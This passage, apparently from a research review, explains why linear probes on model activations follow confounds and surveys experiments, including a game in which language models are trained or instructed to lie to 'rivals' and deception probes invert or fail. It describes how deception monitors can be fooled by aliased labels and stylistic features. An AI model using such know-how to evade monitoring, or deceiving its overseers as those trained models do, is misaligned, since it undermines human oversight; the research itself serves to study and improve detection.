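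The preference for features with larger variance does not depend on the label or distinguish confounds from core features. It helps if the target has the larger variance, but does harm if the confound does. A text's topic or format, for example, may well be more prominent than whether its author is lying. In the ridge example with a noiseless core feature, multiplying the confound by 5 doubles its influence on the score relative to the core feature, from 0.47 to 0.94.

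Holstege and colleagues simulated the effect with 1,000 training examples. The core feature was y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The confound was 5 times the sum of a and the same amount of noise. The values of a and y matched in 90% of the examples. They added a varying number of pure noise coordinates, with a typical combined length of 20, and tested on data where a and y were unrelated.

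The ordinary probe did worse and worse as the number of noise coordinates grew, even though the core feature predicted the label almost perfectly. With enough noise coordinates, the probe could use the confound to classify the majority of training examples and memorise the roughly 100 conflicting ones by their individual noise. Shifting the score of one example by 2 through a noise vector of length 20 adds only about (2/20)² = 0.01 to the squared length of the weights. Memorised noise is useless on new data, so the probe could use only the core feature and the confound to classify the conflicting test examples, and the confound pulled their scores the wrong way.

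Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, had already traced this pattern to a preference for solutions that memorise fewer examples. This preference explains why a larger model can have a lower average error but a higher error on minority groups. Probes on language models can also memorise examples when they have more coordinates than training examples, as those of Ying and colleagues do.

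### What whitening removes

Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. All the λₖ become 1, so the penalty no longer favours any direction. Whitening doesn't require labels for the confound, or even a suspicion that one exists. Standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately, is not enough, because correlated coordinates can still combine into a direction with large variance.

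Holstege and colleagues show that the widest-margin probe on whitened data minimises the average squared score, subject to every example scoring at least 1 on its correct side. This penalises large scores. A probe that adds the confound to the core feature gives larger scores where the two agree and smaller ones where they conflict, while a probe on a clean core feature gives all examples scores of the same size. In the simulation, whitening made worst-group accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and the whitened probe still did much better than the ordinary one when there were more.

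They also prove what the whitened probe converges to when the noise coordinates outnumber the examples and both numbers grow. With equal noise σ in the two features, training correlation r, and the confound multiplied by γ, the weights approach

weight on the core feature = (1 + σ² − r²) / ((1 + σ²)² − r²)

weight on the confound = r σ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − r²))

These are the least-squares weights from the two-feature example with s = t = σ, except for the division by γ, which exactly offsets the confound's larger scale. Whitening therefore removes the effect of variance but not the effect of noise. In the simulation σ was 0.1 and r was 0.8, so the core feature's influence on the score is about 46 times that of the confound. With σ = 1 it would be only 1.7 times. Whitening could therefore remove nearly all of the problem in the simulation, but it would have left most of it in place if the core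 feature had been as noisy as the one in the table above.

The results on real data were mixed. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on Waterbirds and on CelebA (photographs of faces, with blond hair as the target and gender as the confound), then fitted logistic regressions to its last layer. They did the same with the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The task there is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and negation words are correlated with contradiction. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardising. It also gave a statistically significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

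The whitened probe on MultiNLI did rely on directions with smaller variance, as intended, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require some of it. The method's main limit is that it helps only if the confound is among the high-variance features, which nobody can check without knowing what the confound is. The MultiNLI result is probably the more relevant one for probes on language models, although a single text dataset is weak evidence. All three networks had also been fine-tuned on the confounded task, which may have increased the confound's variance. Language models probed for deception have usually had no such training.

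Whitening also becomes unreliable when the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and rescaling them to variance 1 inflates noise. Plain whitening did badly in the simulation under these conditions, so Holstege and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before rescaling. The estimator made no significant difference on the real benchmarks.

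Whitening also moves a penalised probe towards least squares, which did badly in the suppressor example once the background features' correlations changed. Whitening is therefore a better choice when the main danger is a prominent confound than when it is a change in these correlations.

### What more data changes

More data from the same source does not correct for a noisy core feature, because r s² / D is the value that the fitted weight approaches as the dataset grows. A less noisy reading of the core feature would help, for example one from another layer or one averaged over several tokens. Data with a smaller r would also help.

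More data reduces the effect of variance in some cases. With a fixed number of coordinates, additional examples make the conflicting ones harder to memorise. In the ridge formula from the first section, the penalty enters as λ/n, so a fixed λ matters less as n grows. But people usually choose the penalty again for each dataset by held-out accuracy, and Bombari and Mondelli's result implies that this can keep the penalty at a level where the confound still gets weight.

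Whether more data removes the margin effect depends on which examples it adds. In the four-point case, a million copies of the same points would change nothing, while one hard conflicting example of each class removes the confound. A larger random sample will contain more hard conflicting examples, but also harder examples of the majority kind. In Nagarajan and colleagues' bounds, the effect depends on the ratio ρ. If the weights needed to separate the data level off as the sample grows, ρ approaches 1 and the confound disappears from the fitted direction. If they keep growing as some power of the sample size, ρ stays the same. If the sample becomes so large that no hyperplane separates the classes, the margin argument no longer applies and the noise in the core feature determines the weights.

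### Refitting on balanced groups

A more direct remedy is to make r zero in the data used for fitting by balancing the groups, so that each combination of target and confound has the same number of examples. The numerator r s² is then zero, so the weight on the confound is zero however noisy the core feature is. This also holds with a ridge penalty, because r still multiplies the whole numerator.

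Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on networks that had already learned to rely on a confound. They discarded each network's last layer, which is a linear readout of the features below it, and fitted a new logistic regression to the same features using a small balanced set. The set contained every example from the smallest group and the same number drawn from each of the other groups. They repeated this ten times with different draws and averaged the weights. The table gives their results in percent, including those for CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the confound is the demographic groups a comment mentions.

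| Benchmark | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The features below the last layer didn't change, so these networks must already have represented the core feature well, and much of the failure came from how the last layer weighted it. This is encouraging for probes, which are also linear readouts. The average accuracies fell by up to 5 points because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the confound is useful. In the two-feature example, the corresponding drop is from 95% to 84%.

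Instead of discarding majority examples, one can keep them all and give the minority more weight in the loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this fails in models large enough to fit all the training data, whereas discarding majority examples works. The margin argument explains why. Giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it, which doesn't move the widest-margin separator. Discarding majority examples can move it, because this removes some of the hard examples that made the shortcut useful.

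Discarding examples can leave a very small balanced set. In Holstege and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, the smallest group in the validation data has 13 images, so each balanced set has 52. In a set that small, some features will correlate with the label by chance, and those with a large variance will again get weight easily. This may be why whitening before the balanced refit further improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It made no significant difference on CelebA and MultiNLI.

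Refitting the last layer can only reweight what the network already represents, which sometimes isn't enough. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture and more on shape. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The refit also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

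Refitting on balanced data mainly requires someone to have identified the confound and labelled it, at least in a small dataset. Sometimes researchers can instead construct balanced data without labelling the confound. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, refitted a classifier on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which made it more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds. For a truth probe, the equivalent would be to write true and false statements in every style that might matter. Either way, the balance covers only the confounds that somebody thought of. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the balanced refit to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

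## Experiments that plant a confound and measure which feature the probe follows

The derivations so far assume that the core feature and the confound are known. In a real model nobody knows them in advance, so researchers test the predictions by planting a confound. They pick a second property of the inputs, set how often it matches the target in the training data, and test the probe on inputs where the two don't match. If two training sets differ only in this correlation and their probes behave differently, the correlation caused the difference.

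Experiments with planted confounds can't show how often such correlations occur in real training sets, and a planted confound may be far more conspicuous than a natural one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes fitted to unaltered data often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. It compares each probe with a deliberately misaligned one, which detects features that occur with the concept but aren't necessary for it. So probes also rely on confounds that nobody planted, although a result for one collection of concepts doesn't show how common this is for others.

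### Probes for a concept that the activations don't contain

Kumar and colleagues, who proved that a probe can use a confound it doesn't need, also ran experiments on four text datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network on a main task, then trained a probe to predict a different property, the concept, from the network's activations. The main-task label was the confound.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
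|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |

The parameter κ controls the correlation between the two labels. It is the share of examples on which they agree, counting contradiction together with negation as agreement. The labels are uncorrelated at κ = 0.5 and always agree at κ = 1. In the notation of the two-feature example, κ = (1 + r)/2.

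To get activations without the concept, the researchers trained networks only on examples with the same value of the concept. On MultiNLI, they used only examples without negation words. They then froze the network and fitted a probe for negation on data that included them. With κ at 0.5, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as expected if the activations contain nothing about negation. But accuracy rose as κ rose, and the same happened on Synthetic-Text.

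If the main-task label and the concept agree on a fraction κ of the examples, a probe that reads only the label is right about the concept on that fraction. At κ = 0.8, it can therefore reach 80% accuracy even if the activations don't encode the concept itself.

In another of their experiments, the activations did contain the concept. The probe reached about 94.5% accuracy with uncorrelated labels, and its accuracy rose further as κ increased. This improvement came from the main-task feature, but someone who saw only the higher figure would take it as stronger evidence for the concept.

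The 50% result doesn't prove that every trace of negation was gone, because a linear probe can miss a faint or nonlinear signal. A network may also keep properties that don't help with its task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes an image network trained to classify clothing in pictures that the researchers had tinted with one of ten colours. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and so useless for the task. A probe can therefore pick up a confound whether or not the network relies on it.

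### The spuriousness score

Accuracy can't distinguish a probe that reads the concept from one that guesses it from the main task, so Kumar and colleagues propose a score based on the conflicting examples. Let A be the probe's accuracy on those examples, and A* the accuracy on them of a clean probe, which doesn't use the main-task feature. Then

spuriousness score = |1 − A/A*|

The clean probe is fit to examples that all have the same main-task label, so the label can't help predict the concept. If the clean probe is right on 90% of the conflicting examples and the ordinary probe on 63%, the score is 0.3. A score of 0 means the two probes do equally well, and a score of 1 usually means the ordinary probe gets every conflicting example wrong.

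The score rose with κ whether or not the activations contained the concept. It got close to 1 in experiments with iterative null-space projection, a concept-erasure method that repeatedly fits a linear probe for the concept and removes the probe's direction from the activations. On Synthetic-Text, the score approached 1 in the early rounds at every level of correlation.

Kumar and colleagues also checked the probes' directions without relying on the probe's score. They froze a main-task classifier that didn't use the concept, then removed the probes' directions over several rounds. If the probes had picked out only the concept, the classifier's accuracy would have stayed the same. On MultiNLI it fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every κ above 0.5, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. On Synthetic-Text it eventually fell to 50% at every κ, but sooner when κ was higher.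 This difference in speed is better evidence than the eventual fall, because enough rounds of removal can damage almost any classifier. Accuracy fell less when the classifier was refitted after each round, but with κ above 0.8 it still dropped by more than 20% on the three datasets they tried.

The result matters for methods that use erasure to find out what a model relies on, such as amnesic probing, which removes a concept in this way and treats a drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model used it. Here performance dropped although the classifier had never used the removed concept. Stopping the removal early doesn't avoid the problem. At κ = 0.8 on Synthetic-Text, by the time accuracy first dropped, changing a text's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began.

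Synthetic-Text also allowed a direct check of the score, by adding filler words to lengthen a text and measuring how much a classifier's prediction changed. Across values of κ, this change correlated with the score at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and at 0.95 when 30% were. The support is modest, because the reported p-values (0.04 and 0.003) imply only about six data points in each case and the check used main-task classifiers rather than probes. Like worst-group accuracy, the score requires labels for the confound, which limits its use in practice.

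Short training may explain some of the probes' reliance on the main task. Each probe in the removal experiments was trained for at most about 250 gradient steps, and stopping early leaves more of a confound in the probe's direction. So the experiments confirm that probes pick up a correlated feature, but they don't test the margin argument in isolation.

### Thirty-seven features in pairwise contests

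Kumar and colleagues varied how strongly two labels agree. A study from August 2026 instead fixed the agreement at 100% and varied which properties were competing. An automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out part of this study.

For example, the two features could be language and content type. The training data contain Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other, so a classifier could use either feature to separate them perfectly. This is called perfect aliasing, which means that two candidate labels agree on all the data a probe is fitted to. The test uses the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. If the classifier puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, it has followed language.

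The study ran this contest for 37 features, ranging from all capitals and planted words to tone, argumentative structure, lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 worked as a two-by-two grid. Each pair gave two contests, for a total of 1,326, because one can also train on English code against Spanish prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Passages in both classes drew on the same pool of topics. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and compared probes with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it answers with the right label. The main probe used activations averaged over all tokens in a passage.

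The study measures the result of a contest as a margin in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. For logistic regression, this is the score. The study averages the log-odds over the two test combinations, counting them as positive if the classifier follows feature A and negative if it follows feature B. A margin of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1.

It then gives every feature a single number, its strength s, such that

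margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings such as Elo work similarly. Each player has one number, and the expected result depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. Least squares finds the strengths that best fit all the contests. Adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, because only differences matter. The test of the scheme was to leave out one pair at a time, refit the strengths and predict the result for that pair.

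| | Probes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in margins explained (R²) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |

These predictions are for new pairings of features that have already been in dozens of other contests, so they don't show that one could predict the strength of a new feature. Simpler explanations did worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, topic and paragraph layout 50%, and a model of word frequencies about 67%.

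A human designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks were mainly reading the AI's write-ups, running an automated reviewer and spot-checking that the code reproduced the main numbers. The author thinks the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct, but that at least one conclusion is more likely than not wrong. The biggest worry is the process that generated the passages. The ranking of features for probes is probably among the safer results, since on a sample of 100 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings in four other models from three families. But any fault in the passages may have affected those rankings too.

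### Why the larger activation difference wins

For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how far it moves the averaged activations. The study measured this shift as the difference in mean activations between passages with and without the feature, balanced so that the other feature in the pair cancels out. Even unusual features, such as a planted random string, had about the strength this difference predicts.

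A short calculation explains most of this. Write d₁ and d₂ for the mean activation differences of features A and B. Assume that having feature A adds ½d₁ to a common baseline and lacking it subtracts ½d₁, and likewise for B. The training passages have both features or neither, so the difference of means is w = d₁ + d₂. A test passage with A but not B is at ½(d₁ − d₂) from the baseline, and its score is

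(d₁ + d₂) · ½(d₁ − d₂) = ½(‖d₁‖² − ‖d₂‖²)

The probe follows the feature with the longer difference vector. If A's vector has length 3 and the other feature's has length 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of A. The score is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as assumed in the strength scheme. It does not depend on the overlap between the two directions, d₁ · d₂.

The calculation also explains why it rarely mattered for probes which way the correlation ran. Training on the other two corners gives w = d₁ − d₂ and test passages at ½(d₁ + d₂), so the result is the same. With fine-tuning, it sometimes did matter. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. The author couldn't find out why.

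The formula is exact for a difference-of-means probe and approximate for the strongly penalised logistic regression that the study used. It fits with Holstege and colleagues' eigenvalue argument that penalised probes favour directions with large variance. Over a balanced grid, feature A contributes ¼‖d₁‖² of variance along its own direction, so the feature with the larger activation difference also has the larger variance. Holstege and colleagues' simulation included some conflicting examples, but the feature-strength study had none, so accuracy on the training data couldn't favour either feature and scale could determine which one the probe followed.

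Whitening can't be relied on here for the same reason. The calculation is the same in whitened coordinates, except that each difference is measured relative to the noise along its direction. Suppose feature A has a difference of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 3, while feature B has a difference of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the two directions are at right angles. A's difference is larger before whitening, by 9 to 4 in squared length, and B's is larger afterwards, by 4 to 1. Whitening thus favours the cleaner feature over the larger one, but either could be the target.

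Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a related conclusion for linear networks trained on squared error. In their model the data form clusters, and a shortcut is a feature shared by the largest clusters. Such features have larger eigenvalues and the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training, provided there is some variance within the clusters. If the cluster means are at right angles, the final weight along a cluster's mean has the size

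p m / (σ² + p m²)

where p is the cluster's share of the data, m the length of its mean vector and σ² the average variance within clusters. Lim and colleagues point out an awkward consequence, which is that the eigenvalue grows with m while the weight can shrink. With p = 0.5 and σ² = 1, doubling m from 2 to 4 lowers the weight from 0.33 to 0.22. But what the feature adds to the score of a typical example is the weight times m, and this rises from 0.67 to 0.89. So a smaller weight doesn't contradict the finding that features with large activation differences win.

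Least-squares probes without a penalty may not prefer large differences. The formula from Emneby and colleagues implies that they can have nearly the opposite fault. With such a probe, the ranking of the 37 features could be quite different.

### Where lying, sycophancy and harmfulness rank

Leetspeak (writing with digits in place of letters) and the choice between Spanish and English were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Harmfulness varied more in rank in the middle layers, while the other three stayed near the bottom at every layer. The pattern was broadly the same in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, although harmfulness was stronger relative to the other features.

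If this ranking carries over to real monitoring data, a probe trained to detect deception would follow almost any stylistic difference between the deceptive and honest training examples more than it follows deception. But deception may rank low partly because of averaging over tokens. Leetspeak affects nearly every word, while one false claim may affect only a few. If a feature affects only 5 tokens out of 200, its shift in the average is a fortieth of its shift in those tokens, and its strength grows with the square of the shift in the average.

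But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the author also made the losing features more intense, and this had little effect. For lying, this meant passages in which every sentence was blatantly false. The probe's margin moved by only 0.22 on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 in decisive contests, and just one of 663 contests changed its winner. Apparently, lies that seem more outrageous to a human reader don't move the model's activations much further. In images, a more prominent shortcut can have a clearer effect. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, the patch became more strongly aligned with the directions that a network learns first.

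The "lying" passages were false statements that another model had written on request, and Qwen only read them. A model that is itself deceiving someone may represent lying more strongly or less strongly, and we can't tell which from these contests.

### Fine-tuning and naming the intended feature

Fine-tuned models often followed a different feature from the probes. The two rankings of the 37 features had a rank correlation of 0.63. Planted strings, for example, were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The author couldn't establish the cause, but suspects that fine-tuning can use the model's attention to find cues that occupy only a small part of the text. The activation difference at the last prompt token, where the model is about to answer, predicted fine-tuning strength better than the averaged difference (a rank correlation of 0.85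 against 0.63).

Naming the intended feature in the prompt also affected fine-tuned models and probes differently. One prompt told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, such instructions moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, though some features that were already very strong became weaker. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Naming the feature barely changed what the probe followed, although the instruction came before the passage and so could have influenced how the model processed every token in it. The instruction seems to have changed the model's answer but hardly changed its representation of the text.

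On this evidence, fine-tuning is easier to steer towards a weak feature than a probe is. But when two features were about equally strong, the fine-tuned model gave nearly every input the same label in about 40% of runs, using neither feature.

### Adding examples that break the tie

The study also added conflicting examples, labelled by the weaker feature, to the training data. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect of these examples depended on their number rather than their share of the data. This is closer to the margin argument, where the result depends on which examples are present, than to the least-squares formulas, where it depends only on the correlation r.

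In another test, the author added one whole missing corner of the grid to the training data and tested on the other. For example, a classifier for lying trained on emotional true passages and flat false ones, where tone matches truth, would also be trained on flat true passages and then tested on emotional false ones. Across all 663 pairs, adding the third corner usually moved the margin by 10 to 20 towards the intended feature, and the classifier got the fourth corner right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the confound was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7, and most of those failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third corner made almost no difference when the confound changed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

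## When two labels agree on every training example

Perfect aliasing can arise by accident in the training data for truth probes, whereas the experimenter created it deliberately in the contests between pairs of features. Suppose researchers fit a probe only on prompts where they expect the model to answer honestly. The true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are then always the same. The probe could be tracking either one, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't show which.

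### The ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem with a game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code in the prompt such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change on every trial.

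Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial. With the flag set to 1 and the code above, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model is supposed to report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if that letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit the model does report | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

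If the model simply answered 0 or 1, the prescribed answer and the printed symbol would always agree, so a probe might only be detecting the symbol the model is about to print. The random code prevents this, but truth and the prescribed answer still agree on every ally trial.

The probes were penalized logistic regressions fitted to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Ally-fitted probes used only ally trials, while mixed-fitted probes used both ally and rival trials. Jayabahu tested both kinds on held-out rival trials, about 150 for each model.

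### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

An ally-fitted probe's AUROCs on rival trials, one for truth and one for the prescribed answer, always sum to one. The proof takes two lines:

1. On ally trials the two sets of labels are identical, so fitting a probe to either set gives the same weights and the same scores.
2. On rival trials each label is the opposite of the other, so any pair of trials that the scores rank correctly for truth, they rank wrongly for the prescribed answer.

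Therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

with tied scores counting as half. This holds at every layer of every model, because it follows from the labels alone. It doesn't determine which of the two AUROCs is the large one. But a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.2 on rival trials is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.8, and nothing in the fitting data favours the first description.

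### What the probes scored

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC for truth averaged 0.006 over three training runs, while the mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three. The table gives the ally-fitted results for several models, all of which answered allies truthfully at least 99.6% of the time. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 for each model.

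| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe, AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 |

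Llama and Mistral, the two models whose probes didn't invert, gave every rival the same answer regardless of the true bit. Llama always answered 1 and Mistral always answered 0, so about half their answers were false by chance, not because the models had learned to lie selectively. The overall rate of false answers can't be used to distinguish the two, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the true bit.

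In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probe directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. The mixed-fitted probe therefore isn't just the ally-fitted probe with its sign flipped, which would give a cosine similarity of −1. In the early layers the two directions were nearly the same.

The calculation from the feature contests may explain why some probes invert. Suppose the activations are y·d₁ + z·d₂, where y is the true bit and z is the answer the model is preparing, both written as +1 or −1. On ally trials z equals y, so a difference-of-means probe fitted to them points along d₁ + d₂. If the model always lies to rivals, z equals −y on rival trials, and the probe inverts there if d₂ is longer than d₁, which is plausible close to the output. In that case, fitting the probe on equal numbers of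 ally and rival trials makes the d₂ terms cancel in the class means, leaving d₁. If the model instead gives every rival the same answer, z doesn't vary, and the probe fitted on ally trials ranks rival trials by truth unless d₁ and d₂ are strongly opposed.

This fits most of the table, but Jayabahu didn't test it. The instructed Gemma model fits less well because it told rivals the truth on a fifth of trials. A probe that read only the model's actual answer would therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.2, well above 0.015. The probe may have been reading how strongly the model favoured each answer, or the answer the instructions prescribed. Scoring the same probe against both labels on trials where the model makes mistakes could separate these explanations, but Jayabahu's results don't include that comparison.

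### Middle layers usually follow the truth

Probes fitted on honest contexts may still work at earlier layers even if they invert near the output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already studied a similar ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a sum counted as correct for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob prompts.

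In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the correct answer. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over datasets and models, the AUROC was 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores. Results were less predictable in later layers, so Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance, on data like the training data, is at least 95% of the best at any layer. This rule requires no labels from prompts where the model is untruthful.

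Jayabahu found a similar pattern in the reward-trained Gemma model. The ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42, but it began to degrade by layer 24, and its score had fallen to zero by about layer 29. Fitting the probe at an early enough layer may therefore avoid the inversion, but the fitting labels are as ambiguous there as at the final layer. A probe in a middle layer follows the truth because of how those models happen to represent the truth.

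### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints often want to know whether the model's representation has changed. If they fit a new probe for each condition, the score can change because the activations changed or because the fitted direction did. To separate the two, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction, froze it, and used it to score rival trials under the other fourteen. Jayabahu also refitted a probe on ally trials for each instruction.

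The refitted probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for the most forcefully worded instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation could not show which was better. Someone who saw only the refitted score could easily conclude that forceful wording made the model hide the truth.

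Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread. Jayabahu compared pairs of instructions under which the model lied to rivals at nearly the same rate. Across these pairs, the median difference was 0.335 for the refitted scores and 0.025 for the frozen scores.

Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it, however. In another experiment, Jayabahu fitted a mixed probe to prompts that stated the bit, froze it and applied it to prompts where the model had to work the bit out. For the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new prompts reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether one direction keeps its meaning across conditions, while refitting with truth labels from both ally and rival trials tests whether the information is still there. Refitting on ally trials alone tests neither, because each refit can resolve the ambiguity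 differently.

### What a below-chance score shows about the model

A truth probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive even when the model's activations still contain the truth. If they contained no information about the truth, the AUROC would be about 0.5, but it is 0.006, so the scores order the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. A prescribed-answer probe would give this result even if the model had not stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it, and the mixed-fitted probe shows that these models' activations still contain the truth.

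Comparing deception learned from rewards with instructed deception can mislead in a similar way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained version and at least 0.985 on an instructed version. But the instructed version lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and also made mistakes with allies, so the gap may reflect those lapses rather than reward training hiding the truth. In eight pairs from other model families, in which both versions followed the rules perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both.

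How often a model lies doesn't reliably predict inversion either. An instructed Mistral model lied on every rival trial, yet its probe scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its answers on the fitting data hardly matched the truth. In three reward-training runs of Llama, the final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on at least 90% of rival trials, then fell to nearly zero. A falling probe score would therefore have been a late warning that the model was learning to lie. The truth remained decodable from the middle layers throughout.

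This doesn't show that perfect aliasing caused the below-chance scores that other researchers have reported for deception probes. Jayabahu acknowledges not having reproduced their experiments. Those probes could have failed because the representation changed, and finding out would require cases where the candidate labels disagree.

### Breaking the tie, and what it costs

Fitting the probe on both ally and rival trials separates truth from the prescribed answer, because the two disagree on rival trials. Similarly, if a truth probe has been fitted only on affirmative statements, adding negated ones separates truth from polarity. But in this game the mixed-fitted probe was also fitted on about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted one. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, though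 extra ally trials alone couldn't have separated them.

The more serious problem is that mixed fitting requires labelled examples of deception, and there may be none if nobody has yet caught the monitored model lying. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes the same difficulty for sensors that an AI system could tamper with, since labels from trusted data are consistent with predicting either the true state or the sensor readings. Unlabelled data from the new setting might be a substitute. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses such data for image and text classifiers when the label and another attribute agree on every labelled example but not on the unlabelled ones. Jayabahu didn't try this on rival trials.

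When the two labels are "the model was told to lie" and "the model lied", the amount of aliasing can be calculated without fitting a probe. If each question appears once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, the labels agree on a share

½[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

of the examples. For one Llama model the lying rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of examples. A perfectly obedient model gives 100%, and then the data contain none of the instruction-conflicting answers that could tell the labels apart.

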